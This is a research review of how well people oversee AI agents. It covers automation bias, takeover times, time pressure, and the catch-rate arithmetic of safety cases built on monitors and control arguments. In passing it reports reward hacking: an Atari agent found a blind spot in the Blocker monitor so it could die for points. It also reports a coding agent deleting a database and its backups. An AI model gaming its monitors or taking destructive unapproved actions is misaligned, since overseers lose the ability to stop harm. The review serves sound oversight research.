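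In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager about the tips in its report. The official answer was that the report was not deceptive, because the agent had disclosed the tips. All three unaided people agreed, while all three who saw Sonnet's candidates called the report deceptive, with less confidence than the unaided group. They seem to have doubted the model's answer but followed it anyway.

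Dividing the question into subtasks had a different weakness. On a set about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so in most sessions people only reviewed its answers. In another case, people had to choose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. The subtasks asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had filled in the same choice for both. All three people accepted it, although the original user and all three unaided people had preferred the other reply. Working through the subtasks took them between one and six minutes, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unaided group, so they appeared to deliberate carefully even though the model had supplied the answer at each step.

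Dividing a question into subtasks also hides some failures. According to Shi and colleagues, an earlier study found that subtasks helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because they addressed the conversation's topic rather than whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An overseer looking for sabotage could have the same problem if each step looks innocent on its own.

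One alternative is to leave people unaided and combine their judgements with the model's afterwards. People and models made different mistakes, so someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided people would have been right on 78% of questions, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone, but in practice nobody knows this. Shi and colleagues tested rules for combining the judgements across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever source was better alone.

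Overseers may not need such a rule when a missed failure is much worse than a false stop, because they can refuse an action if either the person or the model objects. On the robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, adding unaided people's refusals to Sonnet's would have stopped 48 more unsafe tasks and 15 more safe ones. Adding Sonnet's refusals to the people's would have stopped only two more unsafe tasks and one more safe one. Unsafe tasks are rarer in real work, so a larger share of the stops would be false. The gain also depends on people judging for themselves, which they did less when they saw the model's answers.

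### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the AI's answer sways people, asking them to decide first might help. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. They listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while the other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

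The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had set its accuracy to fall over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Judging before seeing the recommendation didn't help. Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there was the share of recommendations that participants rejected. Participants who judged first rejected 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that judging first does harm.

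Participants who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation made their initial classifications about equally well throughout, so they hadn't lost the ability to hear the difference. Their accuracy fell after they saw the recommendation, so some of them must have switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing that the AI was getting worse, and this rose only to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

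Changing a correct answer can be reasonable for someone who believes the AI is better. Suppose an overseer is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the AI is the one in the right are

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6

or six to one. If the AI's true accuracy has fallen to 50%, the odds are one to four, and the overseer should keep their own answer. Deciding first gives the overseer an opinion of their own, but it doesn't tell them that the 96% is out of date. Participants' confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, as though they blamed themselves for the disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track an AI's performance over many patients, are better placed to notice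 such a decline.

The trial used an extreme malfunction. It also always presented the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the result. Some older evidence favours judging first. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every apartment's price before learning that there would be a model, those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than participants shown the formula in the first two experiments. But this compares separate experiments, and the participants who estimated first hadn't heard beforehand that the model was nearly always right.

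Other ways of making people think first, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears, have reduced agreement with both wrong and right answers. This suggests that people mostly became more skeptical of the AI, rather than better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. That skepticism could still be useful when overseeing irreversible actions.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

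Some explanations do help people reject wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave people mazes with four possible exits and an AI that picked the correct one 80% of the time. In one version, the AI only named an exit. In another, it also highlighted its route through the maze, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

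A line showing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced these mistakes in large ones. In a large maze, following the line and looking for a wall was much easier than solving the maze. When people got the same route in words ("left, up, right"), they accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. To use the words, they had to trace the route step by step.

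People also made fewer of these mistakes when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. This can be written as a rule of thumb. If p is the probability of an error, q the chance that a check reveals it, and L the time or money saved by catching it, a check is worth making when

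p × q × L > cost of the check

Suppose 1% of an agent's results are wrong, a check reveals half the errors, and catching one saves an hour. A check is then worth at most 18 seconds of the overseer's time. Nobody could read a long trace that quickly, so skipping it is sensible. An explanation that allowed an equally good check in ten seconds would make checking worthwhile. If catching an error saves a hundred hours, half an hour of checking is justified, although overseers may still skip it if someone else would bear the loss.

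The rule also explains why it is not enough for a check to be easy. Participants in the Microsoft studies often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Checking the sum may take only a few seconds, but if the agent guessed one of the prices, q for that check is close to zero. For the aquarium task, a useful explanation would show each price next to the part of the official website where the agent found it, and leave an obvious gap for any price it didn't find there. A paragraph describing how the agent compared the prices takes longer to read and is less likely to expose the guess.

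Explanations are therefore most likely to help when they let an overseer check the result against something other than the agent's own account, with less work than redoing the task. The prompts that stated an action's consequence may have worked partly because volunteers could compare one sentence with the user's instructions. A spreadsheet agent that shows the single formula behind hundreds of cells also makes checking less work. An assistant can also supply evidence without a conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion.

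In the maze, the line always showed the route behind the AI's answer, so a wrong answer always left a visible fault. An agent's explanation, however, may not match what it did, so an overseer may find no fault in the explanation even when the agent has made a mistake. Links to the original web page, database entry or file are safer, as long as the software takes them from the run itself and the agent can't choose which ones to show.

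In the most effective version of the maze, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but the software had to detect the crossing to change the colour. If software can detect an error that reliably, a developer could have it reject the answer automatically and leave the overseer to check for errors that software can't find. The overseer has to find those without the colour change, and in the large mazes people with the plain line still accepted some wrong exits.

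## Time pressure and the time needed to step in

Under time pressure, an overseer may misjudge an action they would have judged correctly with more time, or judge it correctly but step in too late. A clearer prompt can improve a rushed judgement, but it can't help if the overseer sees it after the damage has happened.

### The time budget

An intervention prevents irreversible harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

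The right-hand side is the overseer's time budget. Noticing means seeing that something unusual is happening. Understanding means working out that it is harmful and that the agent won't correct it by itself. Acting includes the time the system takes to carry out the overseer's command.

A car travelling at 70 km/h towards an obstacle 60 metres away leaves its driver about three seconds to step in. When a payment agent sends money to a fraudster, the time available depends on the bank. If transfers are instant and final, the overseer must act before the agent sends the order. If the bank holds the day's payments until 5 pm, the overseer has three hours to stop a mistaken payment made at 2 pm. A trading agent's order may go through in milliseconds, but the loss can keep growing until somebody closes the position, so an overseer who steps in late may still save part of the money.

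People may have days or only seconds to respond to a coding agent's mistake. If a project keeps its old versions, someone can reverse a bad edit days later. But the coding agent that deleted a company's database and backups took about nine seconds, while volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues needed a median of 16 seconds to judge even the shortest approval prompts. An observer who took 16 seconds to judge the deletion would have reached a decision about seven seconds after it finished.

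Interventions can come too late even when the average one fits the time available. Suppose an overseer has 30 seconds to step in and needs 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, about 11% of interventions will come too late. An overseer who recognises 60% of harmful actions would then prevent about 54%, or fewer if the failures that are hardest to recognise also take the longest to stop.

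### How long drivers take after an alarm

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving studies. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself, then sounds an alarm and hands control to a person who has been doing something else. Takeover time is the time from the alarm until the person first steers or brakes.

Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of driver takeover time in 2019. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reuses their data, which consist of 519 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, and 18 variables that influence them. The variables include the driver's age, the type of alarm, what the driver was doing beforehand and how urgent the situation was. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), puts the average across studies at 2.72 seconds,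 but the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators. This variation is too great to use 2.72 seconds as the takeover time for a different task, especially overseeing a coding agent.

A quick response can still be a poor one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments that varied how long before a hazard the takeover alarm sounded. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another, they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. With less warning, drivers seem to spend less time understanding the situation. An overseer who stops an agent within two seconds of an alarm may similarly have reacted to the alarm without working out what was wrong.

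Some alarms come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations their software couldn't handle. When the cars drifted out of their lane, the alert for the driver to take over came only about half a second before the drift. An AI agent that reports a problem after it has started deleting files similarly warns its overseer too late.

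### Failures without an alarm

Agents often fail without any alarm, so studies of silent failures in cars are a closer comparison. People who only supervise a car tend to respond later than people who drive it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when the car was steering itself, and they were closer to a collision when they made it.

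In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people supervise a simulated car as it followed a bend at about 18 mph. On each trial the software began to steer slightly wrong, and the participant had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over. Without intervention, the car would have left the road after 2 to 20 seconds.

Participants always took over before the car left the road, although it still went off afterwards in 0.25% of trials. They also slowed down when they had more time:

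time to spare at takeover ≈ 0.33 s + 0.36 × time budget

With a time budget of two seconds, drivers took over after about one second. With five seconds, they took almost three. Each extra second therefore left them only about a third of a second more to spare. One explanation is that drivers respond once enough evidence of a problem has built up, which happens slowly when the drift is gentle. A designer who gives overseers an extra minute shouldn't assume they will finish with an extra minute to spare before the harm occurs.

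In half the trials, participants also had to listen for certain letters. This reduced the average time to spare by only a tenth of a second, but it had a larger effect on the slowest responses. When Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate other drivers with two seconds to respond, the listening task raised the predicted share of failures that ended off the road from 1.3% to 4.4%. Most of the variation in response times came from the same person responding faster on some trials than on others, so hiring naturally quick overseers would remove only part of the problem.

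These participants knew that failures were coming and had nothing else to look at. Zhang and colleagues estimated that drivers respond about a second slower when a takeover surprises them than when they have experienced one before. Adding one second to the simulated responses would send the car out of its lane in more than 75% of failures on typical fast bends, where drivers have only 1.6 to 2.7 seconds to respond. When time is this short, a small delay can make a nearly reliable overseer too late in most cases.

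### Watching without understanding

A driver can look straight at a hazard and still react too late. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself reliably for half an hour behind another car, while a safety driver hidden in the back controlled it. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

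Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand to intervene whenever necessary and had named objects in the lane as an example of something the car couldn't handle. Drivers who looked away for too long had also received reminders.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went through the videos to see how drivers spent the time. All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Ten of the 21 who crashed never steered at all. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help: 9 of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

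The drivers' expectations seem to have mattered more. After the event, they rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, and none of the other 30 did. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, over seven seconds before reaching the object, which had been briefly visible from the top of a rise. But the high-trust drivers started steering a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. Nearly all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

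The ratings came after the event, so whether the driver had crashed could have influenced them. Still, the videos suggest that many drivers spent their time budget understanding the situation rather than noticing it. The same could happen to a developer who sees an agent start to delete a folder and assumes that it has made a copy. Requiring the developer to keep the agent's window open, like requiring a driver to keep their hands on the wheel, would ensure that someone is present but not that they will recognise the need to act.

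Measuring this delay in everyday use of agents would be difficult. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many drivers take over without any alarm, so there is no obvious point at which to start timing. The researchers therefore timed drivers' actions relative to when the automation switched off. A log of when a developer pressed "stop" has the same limitation, because it doesn't show when the trouble first became visible. Even trained operators may step in too late, as when two of Waymo's cars collided after their operators had taken over.

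### Slowing the agent down

If an agent acts too fast for its overseer, a developer can slow it down. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) did this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Such an agent normally has to cause a disaster before it can learn to avoid one, and the researchers wanted it to learn without causing any.

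The researchers defined a disaster for each game: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about four hours, with the game slowed down, one of them watched every frame and blocked any action that was about to cause a disaster. The software substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the human's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

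In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a disaster, whereas agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed there after 16 million frames. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames that the human had judged. After retraining, the death rate was a twentieth of its earlier level. So the human had made errors even with the game slowed, and the Blocker had learned from them.

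The task was also unusually easy for a human, because the researchers chose only disasters that an overseer could prevent at the last moment without skill at the game. Many of an agent's worst mistakes can't be prevented that way. By the time a coding agent's faulty design causes visible trouble, for example, blocking the next command may achieve little.

Even so, the labour could become enormous. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

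total time = time per observation × observations per disaster × disasters needed to train the Blocker

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted disaster × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Attempts were this frequent because the new agent kept trying to do the forbidden thing. After it had learned not to, there were about 100,000 observations per attempted disaster. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the human would have had to watch continuously for 110 days, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate at least a year.

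The human time required therefore rises as the agent gets safer, because the overseer has to watch more harmless actions to see each dangerous one. These estimates are for training one kind of classifier from scratch. A language model that can already follow instructions might need far fewer examples, but someone would still need enough real failures to check how well it worked.

Slowing the agent also works only in settings that a developer can pause, such as a game or a coding task, and not in traffic or a stock market. Robotics researchers have recently tried to remove the human from most of these split-second decisions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent decides when to interrupt a learning robot, what to do instead and when to hand control back. A human can still take over as a last resort, but has to notice when both agents have failed.

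### Judging in a hurry

Even when the overseer has time to intervene, a deadline can make the judgement worse. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. In a common model, a person gathers small, noisy pieces of evidence until they have enough to decide. If the pieces are independent and arrive at a steady rate, d′ grows with the square root of the time spent, so halving the time reduces d′ by about 30%.

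Suppose the hypothetical overseer from the first section needs 30 seconds to reach a d′ of 1.9, and their criterion stays at 0.7:

| Time per action | d′ | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1.9 | 60% | 5% |
| 15 s | 1.3 | 49% | 9% |
| 7.5 s | 0.95 | 41% | 12% |

In this model, time pressure makes both missed failures and false stops more common. Someone who responds to a deadline by approving more readily would also miss more failures, but would make fewer false stops. If the prompt leaves out the relevant fact, extra time won't improve the judgement.

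Experiments on AI advice suggest that hurried people save time partly by agreeing with the AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien. The others saw no timers.

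| | Average score, without → with timers | Time per alien | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 s | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 s | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 s | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure lowered people's scores by only 3 points when they had the AI's advice, compared with 15 without it. But following the advice is a good way to save time only when it is right. When it was wrong, hurried people who saw the advice first followed it far more often, a statistically significant difference. The last column therefore matters more for oversight than the scores do, although it makes the effect look more serious than it was because it counts second-best medicines that would still have worked.

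In an earlier experiment, 159 people did the same task in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Agreement with bad advice didn't rise significantly with the timers, but the comparison was unclear because people who had worked with timers kept answering quickly once the timers were removed. If overseers behave the same way, lifting a deadline might not restore their usual care straight away, though a short task about alien medicine can't show how long such a habit would last.

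### Who relies on the AI more

Swaroop and colleagues also divided people into those who followed bad advice more often than most and those who followed it less often. People tended to stay in the same group from the first half of the session to the second, with or without timers, and those who followed bad advice more often also answered faster. Personality questions didn't significantly predict which group someone would be in. This suggests that a company would learn more from testing overseers on planted failures than from giving them a questionnaire.

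On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. Answering first only slowed the less reliant group. This analysis was exploratory, and the physicians in the trial by Schlicker and colleagues didn't benefit from judging first, so this isn't strong evidence for having people answer before they see advice. The experiment also can't show whose reliance rises most under pressure, because each person worked either with timers or without them.

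*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the same 28 participants with and without time pressure as they assessed pathology images with AI advice. Their average reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. People with less confidence in their own unaided judgement tended to rely on the AI more, though this link was borderline. The measure combines reliance on good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether participants accepted more errors under time pressure.

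Time pressure can reduce reliance on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to decide after seeing the advice usually made them rely on it less, presumably because keeping their first answer was quicker. Hurried people may do whatever takes the least effort, which for an overseer facing an approval prompt is usually pressing "yes".

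Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to everyday work with coding tools, reported in *Offloading Score*. They gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Software used recordings of each session to estimate how many steps the work would have taken without AI and what share of those steps the tools had saved. The estimated share was 45% for developers with one hour and 31% for those with four. The developers with one hour also reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with the AI less.

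Delegating more can be a sensible way to meet a deadline, but developers who delegated more generally understood the finished code less well, which would make its faults harder for them to find. Some who had used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task were exceptions. The hurried developers rated their mental workload almost the same as the others did, so a manager who asked only about workload might not notice that hurried staff were relying more on the AI.

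No controlled study has yet varied the time pressure on people overseeing language-model agents and counted their missed failures and false stops. The experiments above suggest that deadlines increase missed failures, and so do the accounts of practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they skip review when they have to deliver. Nobody knows how large the increase is. Researchers could test this fairly simply by repeating one of the approval-prompt experiments and randomly giving half the participants a deadline.

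### Pausing, delaying and undoing

Having the agent pause before an irreversible step is the most direct remedy for stepping in too late, because the agent can't continue until the overseer answers. But this turns live monitoring into an approval prompt, with the 14% to 76% catch rates described earlier. Deadlines also keep approaching while the agent waits, which matters if, for example, a developer has three hours to deliver a product.

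Pauses seem most worthwhile at a few well-chosen points. In a study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, when one early mistake might mean starting again. This preference doesn't show that they caught more errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest having software block unfamiliar actions and a person review them later, when convenient. The person then doesn't need to be ready to step in at every moment, but the software has to recognise every new kind of danger.

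Delayed execution lets the agent keep working while an action waits in a queue. An email might go out after ten minutes, or a payment at the end of the day. The delay adds to the time budget, but it helps only if somebody checks the queue before the action is carried out. Suppose an overseer checks once an hour and catches 60% of the harmful emails they see. With a ten-minute delay, only one email in six is still waiting when they look, so they stop 10% of the harmful ones. With a one-hour delay, they see every email and stop 60% of the harmful ones. Extending the delay to a full day would add nothing unless it led the overseer to check more carefully. For a trading agent, even a short delay could make a good decision worthless.

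Being able to undo an agent's actions postpones the point at which harm becomes irreversible. This works well for file edits and database changes, where a stored copy lets the overseer review the work without time pressure. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent may delete it too. Undoing a change also gets harder as more work depends on it. For example, restoring yesterday's customer records might erase today's orders.

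Salerno and colleagues propose that permission prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how. Irreversible actions would get a stronger warning or require a second confirmation. This would help overseers spend their limited time on the actions that can't be undone. However, a wrong label could do harm, because people would presumably look less closely at anything marked as reversible.

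A designer also has to decide what happens if the overseer doesn't answer in time. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of drivers who had been asleep, gave 30 seconds' warning and then stopped. A payment agent could similarly cancel any large transfer that nobody approves by the end of the day. With this default, a slow overseer causes a false stop instead of a missed failure. If stopping midway would do damage, the agent would need to ask before it begins.

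## What the error rates imply for safety cases

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method, already used in six British industries, to advanced AI. In this version, a developer defines the whole system, including any people who review its output, and lists the outcomes it must not cause. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and estimates how likely the parts are to cause such an outcome, alone or together. The total probability must stay below a limit, and the paper's example is 0.1% over the period of use.

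Human oversight fits what they call a control argument: the agent may be capable of harm, but the measures around it would prevent it. If the measure is a person who steps in, the argument needs four premises:

- The overseer can see the harmful action.
- The overseer recognises it as harmful.
- The overseer stops it in time.
- The rates measured in tests hold in deployment.

Most of the experiments described so far put the harmful action in front of the overseer, so they measured whether the overseer recognized it. In practice, overseers may see very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that staff read about 50 of them. Quick recognition also doesn't guarantee a timely stop. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an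 agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The first three premises combine into one catch rate:

overall catch rate = share visible × share of those recognised × share of those stopped in time

If overseers see 80% of harmful actions, recognise 60% of those as harmful and stop 90% of the recognised ones in time, they stop about 43% of all harmful actions. The rates can be multiplied because the recognition rate covers only actions overseers saw, and the stopping rate covers only actions they recognised.

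Developers have sometimes assumed that human oversight works instead of measuring how well it does. In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that people working under its normal oversight could not cause severe harm, so a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found only a short paragraph of support for this claim and no clear account of what the oversight consisted of. One of their counterexamples was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 without anyone there acting stealthily, after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

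*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's argument but drops the assumption that existing oversight works, because no measurement could confirm or refute it. The paper replaces it with the claim that the checks detect at least a stated share of attempts by a stated kind of adversary, at a false-positive rate the developers can work with. Because this claim concerns both of the overseer's error rates, measurements could refute it.

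### How much harm gets through

Suppose an agent attempts k harmful actions and the overseer's overall catch rate is H. Each action gets through with probability 1 − H, so

expected number of unstopped harmful actions = k × (1 − H)

The overseer stops all of them only by catching the first, the second and every other one. If the catches are independent, that has probability H × H × … × H, so

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − H^k

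For ten harmful actions, the results are as follows. The first and third catch rates are the lowest and highest from the approval-prompt experiments.

| Catch rate | Expected to get through | Chance that at least one does | Overseer divides expected harm by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 8.6 | nearly 100% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 99% | 2.5 |
| 76% | 2.4 | 94% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 65% | 10 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 100 |

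The last column, 1/(1 − H), is probably the most useful for a safety case. Suppose a single unstopped action would be a catastrophe, and the limit on that risk is 0.1% per deployment. Without an overseer, the agent can attempt such an action in at most one deployment in 1,000. An overseer who catches 60% of attempts raises that to one in 400. That is a real improvement, but nearly all of the safety still has to come from the agent or other safeguards. If the agent were certain to make ten attempts, the overseer would need a catch rate of 99.99% to meet the limit.

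The second formula assumes that the overseer's chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others, which is doubtful when many copies of one agent make the same mistake. An overseer who fails to recognise the mistake once will probably fail every time. In the extreme case, a 60% catch rate means a 40% chance that all ten actions get through and a 60% chance that none do. The expected number that get through is still four, but it is much more likely that all ten will. Barrett and colleagues list this kind of shared failure, along with speed and volume of output, among the reasons why AI systems differ from human employees.

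Counting actions also treats them as equally harmful. If overseers are better at catching the worst ones, the expected harm is lower than the count suggests. Estimates of expected harm should therefore use a separate catch rate for each kind of action, not the average.

### A person on top of a classifier

Developers seldom rely on a person alone, and Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as one layer in a larger system for managing risk. It is tempting to multiply the layers' miss rates. If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and a person misses 86%, the two together should miss 9.5%. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers and a classifier judged the same planted commands, provides a check on that calculation:

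| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and the other 110 got through. Adding a person therefore cut the classifier's misses by 5.2%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. Six is a small count, but the whole 95% interval for the testers' catch rate, about 2% to 11%, is below 13.6%.

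The likely reason is that some dangerous commands are hard for both people and software to recognize. Suppose half of all dangerous commands are obvious and half are subtle, and two layers each catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each layer then misses 50% overall. Multiplying those miss rates gives 25% getting past both layers, but the true figure is 41%, nearly all of them subtle. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few unusually deceptive ones could account for much of the overlap.

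The user adds even less in auto mode, because Claude Code runs whatever the classifier allows without asking. The user gets involved mainly when the agent asks for permission after a block, or when the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The user can then correct a mistaken block, but any actions the classifier wrongly allowed have already run. A safety case for auto mode therefore can't count the user's answers to prompts as a second chance to catch those actions.

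In some other tasks, people's mistakes overlap less with a model's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people kept about three-fifths of their usual accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong, while Anthropic's testers kept less than two-fifths of theirs on commands that the classifier missed. Shi and colleagues also found that errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. A person may therefore be a better second layer than another model of similar accuracy, as long as the person judges without seeing the first model's answer.

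### How many tests a claim needs

A catch rate from an experiment is an estimate, so a safety case should use the lower end of its confidence interval. For 143 catches in 1,053 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%, and the safety case should use 11.6%. High catch rates are harder to establish because the developer has to rule out even a small number of misses.

Suppose an overseer's true catch rate is 99%. The chance of catching n planted failures in a row is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Someone who has caught 299 out of 299 has therefore done something that an overseer at or below 99% would do less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Other claims need the following:

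| Catch rate claimed with 95% confidence | Planted failures to catch without a miss |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Supporting a claim that an overseer catches at least 99% of cases takes 299 tests if the overseer misses none, and 473 if they miss one. An overseer whose true rate is exactly 99% would fail the 299-test version 95% of the time, and an overseer would need to catch about 99.8% to have an even chance of passing. None of the experiments on agents comes close to supporting such a claim about people.

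Testing the same people repeatedly provides less information than testing different people, because someone who is careful on one test tends to be careful on the next. A standard correction divides the total number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If 30 overseers face ten planted failures each and ρ is 0.2, the 300 tests provide about as much information as 107 independent ones.

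The developer also has to measure how often reviewers make mistakes, not only how often they disagree. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an AI reviewer and a person evaluate tenders. Their inconsistency rate was 2.8%, and the case shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit of 5% set in advance. Setting the limit first is good practice because it prevents the developer from choosing one to fit the results. But a low rate of disagreement doesn't establish a low rate of error, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

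### From the test to the job

Planted failures may not resemble natural ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds somebody thought to plant. The measured rate also depends on the mix of those kinds. In the Python study, 9 of 12 participants fixed the billing defect but only 1 of 12 fixed the scheduling defect. A test with equal numbers of each would give a fix rate of 42%. If nine out of ten natural failures resembled the scheduling defect and the rest resembled the billing defect, the same people would fix only 15% overall.

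Pistillo and colleagues add that tests probably overstate how often reviewers detect harm in practice, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The low base rate of harm in ordinary work is another reason to expect tests to overstate detection. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they can miss a threat without looking at it.

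A developer's own staff might do better than the testers. A company's database administrators, for example, might catch far more than 13.6% of commands that threaten their own database, but nobody has published an experiment on this. Training doesn't guarantee accuracy, since radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers in the clinic. A developer should therefore test the staff who will do the job, rather than use the testers' rate or assume that its own staff are better.

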